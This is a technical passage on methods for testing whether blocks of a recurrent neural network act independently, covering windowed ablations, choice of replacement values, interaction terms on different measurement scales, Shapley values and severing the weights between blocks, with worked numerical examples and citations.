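The key k_t and the value v_t are vectors, α_t sets how quickly old memory decays, and β_t sets how strongly the head writes. The layer computes all four from its input, not from the old state, so for a fixed layer input, no head's state can affect another's. The update is also linear in the state, so the recurrence avoids the problem with the nonlinearity.

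The equation allows a finer split, into columns, because the matrix in parentheses multiplies each column of S_{t−1} separately, so no column affects another. Rows can affect each other, depending on the key k_t. With α_t = 1 and β_t = 0.5, the weight between the two rows is −0.24 when k_t = (0.6, 0.8) and zero when k_t = (1, 0). Because the key changes with every token, rows that are independent at one step can affect each other at the next.

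Other current designs differ in how much they mix inside a head. In *Complex KDA*, Siems, Grazzi and colleagues (2026) explain that Mamba-2 multiplies a head's whole state by a single number, which mixes nothing. Kimi Delta Attention (KDA), which they list in several recent models, including Kimi K3, has an update like Qwen's but gives each row its own decay rate. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes a model with three KDA layers for every attention layer. *Improved state mixing in higher-order and block diagonal linear recurrent networks* (2026) describes networks with explicitly chosen blocks, which mix densely inside each block and not at all between blocks.

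The separation ends when the heads' outputs leave the layer. The Qwen model normalizes and gates these outputs, then combines them through one matrix. Normalization can itself let one head affect another, since it divides each unit's activity by a size computed from several units. Models without attention layers mix their heads in a similar way. In *xLSTM 7B*, Beck, Pöppel and colleagues (2025) describe 32 stacked blocks with eight heads each. In each block, a matrix combines the heads' outputs, and a small feedforward network then processes the result.

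A head in the first layer can therefore affect every head in the second. It can change what they store and how long they keep it, because the second layer computes its α_t and β_t from the mixed input. On fixed text, influence runs only from lower layers to higher ones, so two heads in the same layer cannot affect each other's states. Their contributions to the final output are not independent, however, because later layers combine them nonlinearly. During generation, heads in the same layer can also affect each other's states, because a change in one head can alter the next token, which enters at the first layer and reaches every head in the model.

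## Removing one block at a time

Tracing the connections between blocks shows only where influence could travel. To find out which blocks the network's performance depends on, researchers usually ablate a block. They overwrite its activity, let the network continue and measure performance on each task. In a recurrent network, the overwritten values enter the next update and affect later ones too, whereas in a feedforward network they pass through the remaining layers once.

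To ablate block A, the analyst replaces a_t with some value v_t after the update at each chosen step. This changes both B's next state and the current output:

```
b_{t+1} = φ(W_BB b_t + W_BA v_t + U_B x_{t+1})
y_t = C_A v_t + C_B b_t
```

If v_t is zero at every step, B runs exactly as if W_BA were zero, but the output also loses A's contribution, so a fall in accuracy could come from either effect.

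Setting all of a block's outgoing weights to zero also removes it from the computation. *Multitask computation through dynamics in recurrent spiking neural networks* silenced clusters of units this way to test whether a task needed them, and ran the network with only one cluster active to test whether that cluster was enough. An LSTM requires more care because it keeps two vectors between steps, a hidden state and a cell state. *Goal-directed navigation in humans and deep reinforcement learning agents* zeroed both. Zeroing only the hidden state would have left the block's memory in the cell state, and that memory would have returned when the ablation ended.

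### Choosing the replacement value

*Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2026) lists three common replacements: zero, the mean, and a value from a run on another input, which it calls interchange ablation. The idealized formulas for M_{16,10} show how much the choice can matter. Neurons 2 and 4 together hold the largest number so far, and neuron 7 subtracts the latest input from that total. Suppose that the inputs are 0.5, 1.2 and −0.3, and that the analyst overwrites neurons 2 and 4 after step 2:

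| Replacement | Total in neurons 2 and 4 | Neuron 7 at step 3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| Zero | 0 | 0.3 |
| Average over random sequences at step 2 | 0.68 | 0.98 |
| Value from a sequence with maximum 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.7 |

Zero carries information here because it means that no positive number has arrived yet. This is true of a quarter of random sequences after two steps but only one in 512 after nine, so zero becomes a less typical replacement value as the sequence goes on. In a network of softplus units, whose activation function ln(1 + e^z) is always positive, a unit's activity never returns to zero.

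The mean is often a milder choice, but it can also be a state that never occurs, such as a mean of 0 for a unit that is always +1 or −1. The analyst also has to decide whether to use one average over all steps or a separate average for each step. In the example, the average maximum rises from 0.4 after one step to about 1.5 after ten, so a single average would be too high early on and too low later.

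Interchange ablation always gives A a state that it actually reaches, but that state may be inconsistent with B's. In the last row of the table, neuron 7 compares an input from one sequence with the maximum of another. If A and B normally hold matching information, such as how many steps have passed, the mismatch can itself impair performance.

*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) cites work by Miller and colleagues showing that scores for how well a circuit explains a network depend on the ablation method. It also cites Makelov and colleagues, who found that replacing activity in a subspace can make that subspace look like the cause of an effect that actually runs through dormant pathways. An effect that appears with several replacement values is therefore better evidence than one that appears only with zero.

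### Drift into unfamiliar states

In a recurrent network, a poor replacement value can also do more damage with each step. Suppose that A's activity is always 1, and that B follows

```
b_t = 0.9 b_{t−1} + 0.2 a_{t−1} − 0.2 + x_t
```

While A is intact, the two middle terms cancel. A is a constant offset that carries no information about the input, so replacing it with its mean changes nothing. Setting A to zero, however, subtracts 0.2 from B at every update. B's state is too low by 0.2 after one step and by 1.3 after ten, and the error approaches 2. The network may then fail at B's task, and the analyst may wrongly conclude that B uses something A computes.

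An ablation can also change the kind of dynamics the remaining units produce. *Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models* (2025) studies networks in which noise makes the hidden state jump between two regions. The researchers ran intact and altered networks for 60 steps from the same starting states, with identical noise. Silencing a few "kick-neurons" stopped the jumps. It also removed a set of eigenvalues associated with the network's orbital motion, which suggests the network had reverted to a single fixed point, a state that the update leaves unchanged.

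The change in dynamics was the finding in that study, but the same kind of change makes it harder to determine what a block contributes to a task. After the block is removed, the remaining units may enter states they never entered during training. If they then fail, their failure would be weak evidence about the block's normal role.

The simplest precaution is to record the surviving block's states and check whether they stay within their usual range. Another is to ablate other units as a control. The navigation study compared two specialized groups of ten units with the ten least specialized units, and in the study of kick-neurons, manipulating neurons outside the relevant populations left the jumps intact. Such controls help rule out the possibility that removing any group of units would have done the same damage.

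The type of error is also informative. *A neural circuit framework for economic choice* reports separately how often a network with a silenced cluster completes a trial and how often its completed choices are right. A network that stops responding may have lost its ability to act rather than its ability to decide. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, found a similar difference when they removed individual weights from networks that could add or multiply. They kept only the weights needed for one operation, then tested the networks on the other. A feedforward network tended to perform the operation it still had, whereas an LSTM tended to give invalid outputs. They took this as a sign that the LSTM's two operations were more intertwined. Drift could also have contributed, since the damaged LSTM ran for several steps.

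An analyst can limit drift by intervening only once. In an experiment on a navigation agent, *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* (2026) reports that runs usually took about 250 steps to converge from a normal start, but about 50 when the network started from a state it had reached after solving the task. They still took about 50 when the researchers kept only selected directions of that state and randomized the rest. The network ran undisturbed after the first step, so it could correct any unusual activity. But this test measures only the effect of the starting state, so it can't show what the randomized directions do later.

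### Double dissociation in networks with many tasks

Yang and colleagues made ablation of this kind a standard way to study networks that perform many tasks. In 2019 they trained single networks on 20 related tasks, such as reporting the direction of a stimulus or choosing the stronger of two stimuli. Networks with softplus or ReLU units usually developed clusters that specialized in subsets of the tasks, and silencing a cluster mainly impaired performance on those tasks. Most networks with tanh units had no such clusters, and Yang and colleagues suggested that methods based on the whole hidden state might suit these networks better.

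Saha and colleagues tested that suggestion. They trained 256-unit networks on 11 of these tasks, reaching at least 95% accuracy on each, and focused on two that have little in common. In Anti, the network responds in the direction opposite to a stimulus. In DM1, it reports the stronger of two stimuli. Judging by how much each unit's activity varied across trials of each task, 74% of units in the softplus networks were specialized for one of the two tasks, compared with 30% in the tanh networks.

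Saha and colleagues then looked for blocks made of directions instead of units. They multiplied the hidden state by a matrix Q to get new coordinates, and divided these into one group for Anti, one for DM1 and a remainder:

```
z = Qh = [z_A, z_B, z_res]
```

They compared three kinds of Q. A permutation only reorders the units, so each block is a group of units. An orthogonal matrix rotates the state. A general invertible matrix can also stretch and skew it, within a limit. They trained Q so that a linear readout could produce each task's correct output from that task's own coordinates. To ablate a block, at every step they computed z, set the block's coordinates to zero, and converted the result back with Q⁻¹ before continuing the run. They tested each ablation on 500 new trials per task.

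Their double dissociation index (DDI) combines four changes in accuracy. Let S_1 and S_2 be the falls in each task's accuracy after the removal of its own block, and C_1 and C_2 the falls after the removal of the other task's block. Then

```
DDI = max( min(S_1, S_2) − max(C_1, C_2), 0 )
```

For example, suppose that removing A's block lowers accuracy by 0.60 on Anti and 0.05 on DM1, and removing B's block lowers it by 0.50 on DM1 and 0.10 on Anti. The index is the weaker intended effect minus the worse side effect, or 0.50 − 0.10 = 0.40. A selective ablation of one block therefore can't make up for an unselective ablation of the other. A score of 0 means that the worse side effect was at least as large as the weaker intended effect, which can happen even when both ablations lower accuracy.

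| Type of block | Softplus | Tanh |
|---|---|---|
| Groups of units | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Rotated directions | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| General linear directions | 0.70 | 0.47 |

In the tanh networks, even the best grouping of units found by search reached only 0.08. So the two tasks depended on largely separate parts of the hidden state, but those parts did not correspond to groups of units, and testing only units would have missed the separation.

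Other results are evidence against the possibility that Q is flexible enough to produce a dissociation anywhere. For two pairs of tasks that share a computation, such as DM1 and a version with a delay between the stimuli, the best linear score was at most 0.05 in either type of network. Saha and colleagues also trained ten tanh networks to report either the motion or the color of a stimulus, depending on a context signal. The learned linear maps scored 0.26 on average in these networks, compared with less than 0.001 for random maps that stretched the state by the same amounts and 0.01 for maps trained on shuffled answers.

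The linear scores for Anti and DM1 match the highest that Saha and colleagues obtained across all the block sizes and stretching limits they tried, so they reflect the most favorable setting. Scores are also hard to compare across tasks because the maximum possible score depends on how often guessing succeeds. The motion-and-color networks were right about 87% of the time, and guessing would be right half the time, so an ablation that reduced one task to guessing and spared the other would score only about 0.37. The maximum is higher in Anti, where a response counts as correct if it falls within 36° of the target, so random directions would be right only 20% of the time.

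The same networks also show why an analyst should not choose blocks by decoding alone. One direction in the hidden state explained 77% of the variance in the strength of the motion signal, another explained nearly as much for color, and a third identified the context almost perfectly. Yet removing any one of these directions at every step changed accuracy by less than 0.5%. The networks may not use those directions, or they may have the same information elsewhere, which an analyst could test by removing several parts together. Removing the context direction may also have little effect because the networks still receive the context signal as an input at every step.

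### Removing a block for part of a sequence

Ablating a block at every step shows whether a task needs it at some point, but not when. A windowed ablation replaces the block's activity only between two chosen steps, then lets the block run normally. This leaves less time for drift and can separate the block's role in storing information from its role in using it.

The effect of zeroing a block can depend heavily on when it is zeroed. With the inputs 0.5, 1.2, −0.3 and 0.9, zeroing neurons 2 and 4 of the idealized M_{16,10} after step 1 erases the 0.5, but the next input is larger and restores the correct maximum. Zeroing them after step 2 erases the 1.2, so after step 4 the pair holds 0.9 instead of 1.2, and it stays wrong until an input of at least 1.2 arrives.

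*Time-Resolved Circuit Discovery in RNNs via Windowed Causal Interventions and Local Linearization* (2025) combines windowed ablations with a linear approximation of the update at each step. The approximation uses the Jacobian, the matrix of one-step effects of small changes, which for a simple recurrent network is W with its rows multiplied by the slopes of φ. The slopes change with the state, so the effective connection between two blocks can be strong at one step and absent at another. The paper reports that in a network that stored values and switched between contexts, the memory circuit stayed stable during a switch while a separate gating circuit reorganized, a difference that an average over the whole sequence would have hidden. *MechInterp for Recurrent Computation* (2026) reports that the approach recovered the relevant circuits with high precision on synthetic tasks whose mechanisms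 were already known.

Osako, Buschman and Sur (2025), in *Reusable modular architecture enables flexible cognitive operations*, applied windowed ablation to two predefined groups of units. They trained networks of 450 units to compare two tones separated by a delay, hold the answer through a second delay and then respond. They also trained 389 of the units to reproduce the activity of two clusters of neurons recorded in mice: a stimulus cluster, active mainly during the tones, and a memory cluster, active mainly during the delays. Silencing the stimulus cluster impaired performance only when done during the tones, and silencing the memory cluster did so only when done late in the delays. Ablation over the whole trial would have shown that both clusters are necessary for the task, but not that they are necessary at different times.

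A window in which ablation does no harm is weaker evidence than one in which it does. If a tone lasts 15 steps and a block is ablated for five of them, the block may recover everything it needs from the remaining ten. The analyst would have to try longer windows before concluding that the block's activity during the tone does not matter.

### One module for all steps or one per step

Windowed results raise the possibility that no fixed group of units does the same job throughout a sequence. *Decomposing a Recurrent Neural Network into Modules for Enabling Reusability and Replacement* (Imtiaz, Batole and colleagues, 2022) compares two ways of handling this. The researchers split trained networks into one module per output label, such as "noun" or "verb". To make the noun module, they removed up to 20% of the units, choosing those less active on nouns than on other words. All the modules then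 processed the same input and voted on the answer.

Imtiaz and colleagues' "rolled" version removes the same units at every step. Their "unrolled" version selects units separately for each step, so it has a different copy of the weights at each position in the sequence. Both worked well for networks that give a single answer, with average accuracy losses of 0.7% for rolled modules and 0.2% for unrolled ones. For networks that give a label at every step, the loss was 50.87% for rolled modules and 1.02% for unrolled ones. Imtiaz and colleagues attribute the difference to the rolled version discarding information about which labels tend to appear at each step.

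Defining a block once and using it at every step is a rolled decomposition, which these results show can fail badly. Translation networks also have many outputs, but rolled modules lost almost no performance on them. Each of those modules handled a whole language instead of a label at each step.

The success of the unrolled modules also isn't evidence that the blocks are independent. Each module keeps at least 80% of the units, so any two modules overlap heavily. An unrolled module also has separate weights for each position, so one built for 100 steps has no weights for step 101 and can't support a claim about longer sequences.

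### Separate tasks with connected blocks

Two blocks can pass a double dissociation test and still exchange signals. Suppose blocks A and B each store +1 or −1 for a different task, and the sign of each block's state gives the answer to its task. If 0.2 times A's state leaks into B, the size of B's state becomes 0.8 or 1.2 instead of 1, but its sign stays correct. Removing A reduces accuracy on A's task to chance and leaves accuracy on B's task at 100%. If B leaks into A by the same amount, the index is 0.5, the highest possible here unless accuracy falls below chance, even though each block shifts the other's state by 20%.

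Accuracy can also remain high because the two blocks are rarely active together. One of Yang and colleagues' networks had two groups of units, each serving a different decision task. Silencing either group made the network fail at that group's task and left the other task intact. Yet the weights between the groups were strong, and each group inhibited the other. The input that signaled one task also suppressed the other task's group, so on each trial one group was already nearly silent and removing it changed little. These ablations could not show what would happen if both groups were active.

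The same problem affects the directions that Saha and colleagues found in tanh networks, where rotated directions can affect each other when both are active. Each trial involved only one task, so if Anti trials produce little activity in the DM1 directions, and DM1 trials produce little in the Anti directions, this coupling would hardly change the scores.

In other cases the exchange between blocks is part of the computation. Osako and colleagues found that the stimulus and memory clusters mattered at different times, but performance fell when they silenced only the connections from the stimulus cluster to the memory cluster during the tones. The memory cluster needed to receive the tone before it could store it, so describing that cluster alone would leave out where its contents came from.

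Independent blocks can also fail the test if tasks share a computation. *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs* (Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo, 2024) found that networks trained on 15 tasks reused the same dynamics when tasks had a step in common. For example, all tasks that required memory for a direction used the same ring of stable states. Removing a cluster that implements this memory would harm all of those tasks.

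Task accuracy therefore can't show whether A affects B. The analyst could compare B's states with A intact and with A zeroed at every step, but this also removes A's contribution to the output. The analyst could instead cut the weights between the blocks, which leaves A running.

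## Removing two blocks together and reading the interaction

An analyst who has removed A and B one at a time can also remove both at once. Let M be any measurement of the network, such as one output at one step or accuracy over many trials. The interaction term compares four values of M:

```
I = M(full) − M(without A) − M(without B) + M(without both)
```

If M measures performance, the interaction I is the drop in M from removing A, plus the drop from removing B, minus the drop from removing both. I is zero when the joint drop equals the sum of the single drops, positive when the joint drop is smaller than that sum, and negative when it is larger. Some papers define I with the opposite sign.

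A negative I often indicates that one block backs up the other. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from GPT-2 small, a language model that uses attention instead of recurrence. On prompts like "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", the model scores "Mary" higher than "John" by an average of 2.57. Removing the three attention heads mainly responsible changes this margin by only 0.28, because eight backup heads compensate. Removing the main heads and the backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects. Single removals would have made both groups look unimportant.

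### What I measures with a linear readout

Suppose that A and B make up the whole network, the inputs are fixed, and M is one output at step t. The analyst ablates a block by setting it to zero at every step. Write a'_t for A's state when B is absent, and b'_t for B's state when A is absent. The four outputs are:

| Blocks present | Output at step t |
|---|---|
| A and B | C_A a_t + C_B b_t |
| B only | C_B b'_t |
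| A only | C_A a'_t |
| Neither | 0 |

Combining them gives

```
I = C_A (a_t − a'_t) + C_B (b_t − b'_t)
```

The interaction I is the change in A's state caused by removing B, plus the change in B's state caused by removing A, each weighted by the readout. If neither block affects the other, both terms are zero. A nonzero I on this scale therefore proves coupling, but not its direction. A constant bias in the readout cancels. The formula also holds for other replacement values, as long as the single and joint ablations use the same ones.

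For example, let each block be one linear unit, with A feeding B:

```
a_t = 0.5 a_{t−1} + x_t
b_t = 0.5 b_{t−1} + 0.2 a_{t−1} + x_t
y_t = a_t + b_t
```

If the input is 1 at step 1 and 0 afterwards, the outputs are:

| Step | Full | Without A | Without B | Without both | I |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0 | 0.15 |

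At step 1, I is zero because A has not yet had time to affect B.

The interaction can also be zero when the blocks are already affecting each other. Suppose we add a weight of −0.2 from B to A. At step 2, A's state is 0.2 lower than it would be without B, and B's is 0.2 higher than it would be without A, so the changes cancel and I is zero. At step 3, I is −0.08. The interaction can also be zero because the readout gives no weight to the part of B that A has changed. That part may still affect the output later, through other units of B.

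Averaging I over sequences can also hide coupling. In a linear network whose inputs average to zero, I is positive on some sequences and negative on others, and its mean is zero however strong the coupling. The analyst should therefore square I, or take its absolute value, before averaging.

### Accuracy, probabilities and other scales

The derivation works because the output is a sum of one part from each block, but most measures of performance are not sums of this kind. Suppose a trial counts as correct only if both blocks give the right answer. The intact network is always right, and its accuracy is 0.8 without A and 0.7 without B. If the blocks are independent and their errors fall on unrelated trials, accuracy without both should be 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. Subtracting the two losses from 1 gives 0.5, so I is 0.06 even though the blocks are not coupled. Taking logarithms of the four accuracies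 turns the product into a sum and makes I zero.

Multiplying the accuracies from the two single removals predicts joint accuracy only if the errors are unrelated. If accuracy is 0.8 without A and 0.7 without B, joint accuracy is 0.7 when every trial that fails without A also fails without B, and 0.5 when no trial fails in both conditions. Long or noisy sequences could easily cause errors in both. A better test compares individual trials. If uncoupled blocks give separate answers and the intact network is always right, a trial should succeed with both blocks removed exactly when it succeeds with A alone removed and with B alone removed.

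Geneticists also have to choose a rule for predicting the combined effect when they disable two genes at once. Fuentes Valenzuela, Francois and Skotheim (2025), in *The Product neutrality function defining genetic interactions emerges from mechanistic models*, compared three rules for predicting how fast yeast grows with two mutations. When the healthier of the two single mutants grew at 72% of the normal rate, the median error was 0.8 percentage points for multiplying the two growth rates, 9.8 for adding the losses and 16.8 for taking the lower rate. They could judge the rules this way because most pairs of genes should not interact. A network with a few blocks doesn't have a large set of mostly non-interacting pairs, so the analyst has to work out the right rule from how the blocks' outputs combine.

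Classification networks usually pass their scores through a softmax, which converts them into probabilities. Suppose that there are two possible answers, and that two uncoupled blocks each add 2 to the score of the right answer relative to the wrong one:

| Measurement | Full | Without A | Without B | Without both | I |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score difference | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Probability of the right answer | 0.982 | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.5 | −0.280 |
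| Log-loss | 0.018 | 0.127 | 0.127 | 0.693 | 0.457 |
| Accuracy | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

Only the score difference gives the correct result. On the other scales, the blocks look like backups for each other because of a ceiling effect. The full network has more evidence than it needs, so losing half of it barely changes the results on those scales. (I is positive for log-loss because a higher loss is worse.) With more than two answers, the analyst should still compare score differences, because adding the same number to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged.

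Log-loss is the right scale in other cases. If each block computes the answer to a separate question, and the total loss is the sum of the two log-losses, the interaction I is zero for uncoupled blocks.

A floor has the opposite effect to a ceiling. Suppose again that A and B are not coupled, but now each stores a bit and the network outputs whether the bits match. Losing either block reduces accuracy to 0.5, and losing the other as well can't reduce it further, so I is 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0.5 = 0.5.

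*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this for transformers. It studies the interaction between one component and the activity that bypasses it. The interaction is zero if the two contributions simply add. Otherwise, its size depends on how much each contribution changes and how sharply the measurement curves between the four conditions. In 99 of 129 small transformers compiled from simple programs, the interaction was below 0.00001 for every component and input pair tested.

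Some interactions don't depend on the scale. Costantino, Fonseca and colleagues (2026), in *Choice of phenotype scale is critical in biobank-based G×E tests*, point out that any nonlinear rescaling of additive effects creates interactions, but that an interaction survives every order-preserving rescaling if one factor's effect changes sign with the other. Vaidvanathan and colleagues found such a case in GPT-2 small. Removing all the heads outside the name task lowered the score margin by 1.44 when the name-task heads were intact, but raised it by 1.08 when the name-task heads had already been removed. A reversal like this shows that two groups interact somewhere, but recurrent blocks could still be interacting in the readout.

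### A copying task with a floor at chance

*Task-Restricted Symmetries in Recurrent Weight Space* (Dräger, 2026) reports all four measurements for a trained recurrent network, though Dräger removes groups of couplings between directions in the hidden state instead of blocks. The network has 72 tanh units. It reads a sequence of eight vectors, each with eight entries of +1 or −1, and then has to replay the sequence without further input. Accuracy is the share of signs it gets right, averaged over 128 steps.

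| Couplings removed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 1.00 |
| Within the leading directions | 0.876 |
| From the other directions into the leading ones | 0.639 |
| Both groups | 0.624 |

These figures give I = 1.00 − 0.876 − 0.639 + 0.624 = 0.109. If the losses added, joint accuracy would be 0.515. Guessing would get half the signs right, and this floor alone could produce the result, so it doesn't show that the two groups of couplings depend on each other.

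Suppose each removal replaces some of the network's answers with random guesses, independently of the other. An accuracy of 0.876 means 75.2% of the answers are kept, since 0.752 + 0.248/2 = 0.876. An accuracy of 0.639 means 27.8% are kept. About 20.9% would then be kept after both removals, giving an accuracy of 0.605 with both blocks removed.

Alternatively, suppose each removal leaves the replay perfect up to some step and at chance afterwards. The perfect stretch would then last about 96 steps after one removal and 36 after the other. With both groups removed, the replay would fail at the earlier step, and accuracy would be 0.639. The observed 0.624 lies between the predictions of these two simple models, neither of which includes an interaction. This doesn't prove that the couplings act separately, but average accuracy can't show that they interact. Score differences at individual steps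 would be more informative, as would accuracy at steps where it stays well above chance after either removal alone.

### Severing the blocks to isolate the readout's effect

To find how much of I comes from recurrent coupling, the analyst can do one more run with the blocks severed. This means setting the off-block weights E to zero, leaving both blocks running, and computing the interaction again. With fixed inputs, no activity can pass between the severed blocks, so any remaining interaction, I_sev, must come from the readout or the scale.

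Only one new measurement is necessary. Holding one block at zero throughout already affects the other exactly as severing would, so the three ablated runs are identical in the intact and severed networks. This gives

```
I = [M(full) − M(severed)] + I_sev
```

The term in brackets is the effect of the coupling on M. When the readout is linear and M is an output, I_sev is zero, so I equals the change in output that severing the coupling causes.

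In the softmax example, if activity from A raises B's contribution from 2 to 3, the full network's score difference becomes 5 and the probability of the right answer becomes 0.9933. On the probability scale, I is −0.2683 and I_sev is −0.2796, so the coupling accounts for +0.0113. The softmax makes I negative, which could be mistaken for a sign that the blocks are backups for each other. The coupling itself makes the right answer slightly more likely.

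The correction matters most when the readout combines the blocks nonlinearly. Béna and Goodman (2025) gave some networks a shared readout for both modules. In others, each module had its own readout and a maximum function chose between them. Some networks had an extra layer of five units before the final readout. A maximum or a nonlinear layer can produce an interaction even between modules with no connections between them.

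The shortcut works only if ablation sets the blocks' activity to zero at every step. If A is instead replaced with a nonzero value v, severing the connections between the blocks also removes the constant input W_BA v that B would have received, and the analyst has to add it back as a bias. If the ablation covers only part of the sequence, or if the network's outputs are fed back as inputs, all four runs are needed in the severed network.

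### Changing when the blocks are removed

Since the interaction I can be zero at one step and nonzero at the next, the analyst should compute it at every step and for sequences of several lengths. The choice of measurement also affects how early a dependence shows up. In the earlier example of a running count that leaks into a yes-or-no flag, the interaction for accuracy on the flag would be zero on every short sequence and change abruptly once the flag flipped. The leak would show up much earlier in the interaction for the flag's score.

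Removing both blocks for the same single step is a poor test of whether they are independent. At that step, the four hidden states are (a, b), (0, b), (a, 0) and (0, 0), and combining them with the signs in I gives zero. In a linear network, I stays at zero at every later step, even if the blocks are strongly coupled. In a nonlinear network, I may be nonzero, but it then mostly reflects curvature.

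Removing the blocks at different times is more useful and also shows the direction of influence. Suppose that the analyst ablates A for some steps and then sets B to zero only at a later step s, where M is the output. Write b*_s for B's state at step s when only A has been ablated. With a linear readout,

```
I = C_B (b_s − b*_s)
```

The terms for A cancel because zeroing B at step s is too late to change A's state at that step, which leaves the effect of A's earlier activity on B. Reversing the order tests whether B influences A. The formula holds even if the recurrent update is nonlinear. Moving s later shows how long A's influence on B lasts, at least in the part of B that the readout uses.

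### More than two blocks

If there is a third block, C, the interaction I between A and B includes an extra term for changes in C's state. C can combine A and B nonlinearly even if neither affects the other. For example, if C computes ReLU(a + b − 1) and both a and b are 1, its activity is 1 with both blocks present and 0 if either or both are removed. Cutting only the weights between A and B does not remove C's contribution to I.

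Pairs of blocks may also be too small a unit of analysis. Suppose that three blocks hold the same information and any one of them is enough for the task. Removing any two does no harm, so the interaction is zero for every pair, but removing all three is disastrous. The interaction term for three blocks can detect this:

```
I_ABC = M(full) − M(without A) − M(without B) − M(without C)
      + M(without A, B) + M(without A, C) + M(without B, C)
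      − M(without A, B, C)
```

The choice of scale matters even more with three blocks. Chitra, Arnold and Raphael (2025), in *Resolving discrepancies between chimeric and multiplicative measures of higher-order epistasis*, examine formulas that calculate the expected combined effect by multiplication but measure departures from it by subtraction. These formulas give the same sign as a fully multiplicative formula for two genes, but can give the opposite sign for three. When they reanalyzed 7,957 reported three-gene interactions in yeast with a fully multiplicative formula, 12% changed sign.

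Testing every combination of blocks soon becomes impossible, because n blocks have 2^n combinations. The table gives the number of runs for a 128-unit ParaRNN layer, which has 64 two-unit blocks. Each run covers the whole set of test sequences.

| Analysis | Runs for 64 blocks |
|---|---|
| Intact network and single removals | 65 |
| The same, plus every pair | 2,081 |
| Search for backups to one group of four blocks | 122 |
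| Shapley values from 1,000 sampled orders | up to about 64,000 |
| Every combination | about 1.8 × 10^19 |

To search for backups, the analyst uses Gong and colleagues' method, measuring the effect of removing each remaining block first with the group of four present and then with it absent. Gong and colleagues prove that the change in a component's effect on the output scores equals the sum of all its interactions with the removed group, including those with several members at once. The measurements take two runs for each of the 60 remaining blocks, plus one run of the intact network and one without the group.

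Another option is to fit a statistical model to a sample of joint removals. *Structure is not mechanism* (2026) applies this to ten rows of weights in DNABERT-2, a language model for DNA sequences. Removing two of the rows separately raised the loss by only 0.0218 and 0.0064, but the effect of removing them together was far from the sum of these. In a fitted model with a term for each of the 45 pairs, this pair also had the largest interaction.

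The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, divides the network's total performance among its parts. The analyst removes the blocks one after another, notes how much performance falls when block i goes, and averages this fall over all possible orders. For two blocks,

```
φ_A = ½ [M(full) − M(without A)] + ½ [M(without B) − M(without both)]
```

In Dräger's network, removing the couplings within the leading directions causes a loss of 0.124 if the other group is present and 0.015 if it is absent. The Shapley value of these couplings is the average, about 0.07, and the other group's is about 0.31. The two values sum to the full loss of 0.376. Dräger also tested a third group, the couplings within the remaining directions, in every combination with these two. Over all eight combinations, the third group's Shapley value is only about 0.0002, and the other two values are almost unchanged.

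Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, used Shapley values on a small recurrent network evolved to play the arcade game Space Invaders. The network had 19 neurons and 51 connections, and it scored 337 on average, compared with 148 for random play. They sampled 1,000 removal orders for the neurons and 1,000 for the connections, which required scoring about 70,000 different combinations, each averaged over 16 games.

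Of the single removals, cutting one neuron's connection to itself did the most damage, yet removing the whole neuron, with all 11 of its connections, did almost no harm. The neuron stood for "no action", and its connection to itself suppressed its activity. Without that connection, activity from an input neuron made it dominate, and the player froze. Also cutting the connection from the input neuron restored performance. The interaction between the two connections was strongly positive. Because the second removal repaired the damage from the first, no order-preserving rescaling of the score could have made the interaction zero.

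Shapley values divide each interaction among the blocks involved, so they do not test independence on their own. With two blocks, each receives half of I. Fakhar and Hilgetag therefore calculated pairwise interactions separately, using a measure that equals I when there are two parts. With more parts, it averages the pair's interaction over the different sets of other parts that could be present.

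With a linear readout, Shapley values at individual steps can reveal coupling. If the blocks are uncoupled, A's value at step t is simply C_A a_t, its ordinary contribution to the output. Fakhar, Dixit and colleagues (2024), in *Downstream network transformations dissociate neural activity from causal functional contributions*, calculated such values for a recurrent network of 36 units that generated a chaotic signal. One unit's activity stayed between −0.0003 and 0.007, but its contribution was considerable. Large readout weights explained part of this mismatch, and the researchers attributed the rest to changes in how the other units interacted after a removal. The network also received its own output as input, which further coupled the units. In the main analysis, the researchers refitted the readout after each removal to keep the network stable. A test of independence should keep the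 readout fixed, because refitting changes C_A and C_B between runs and can create an interaction between blocks that never exchange activity.

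## Cutting the weights between blocks and tracking the hidden state

Cutting the weights between the blocks, unlike ablating a block, leaves both blocks contributing to the output. An analyst can therefore compare the hidden states of the cut and intact networks to measure directly how strongly the blocks affect each other, without relying on task accuracy.

### The procedure

1. Run the intact network on a set of test sequences and store a_t and b_t at every step.
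2. Set W_AB and W_BA to zero. In a GRU or LSTM, do this in every recurrent matrix, including those for the gates.
3. Run the severed network on the same inputs from the same starting state. If the network has internal noise, reuse the same noise.
4. At each step, measure the divergence of each block and divide it by the normal variation of that block's state.
5. Repeat the test on sequences longer than those used in training.

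For block B, the scaled divergence is

```
D_B(t) = sqrt(average of ‖b_t − b̃_t‖²) / sqrt(average of ‖b_t − b̄_t‖²)
```

Here b̃_t is B's state in the severed network, b̄_t is the average of b_t over the test sequences, and both outer averages run over the same sequences. A value of 0 means that severing changed nothing, and a value of 1 means that the severed block's state predicts the intact state only as well as the constant b̄_t does. Intact states from two unrelated sequences differ by about 1.41 on this scale, so a block that reaches 1.41 is as far from its intact state as if it had processed an unrelated sequence.

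Dividing the divergence by the state's normal variation can mislead if a block's state barely varies, because a tiny divergence then looks large. It can also hide growth, since the scaled curve stays flat if the divergence and the normal variation both double over a long sequence. The analyst should therefore plot the unscaled divergence too, and show a high percentile across sequences alongside the average, which can hide a few sequences on which the blocks interact strongly.

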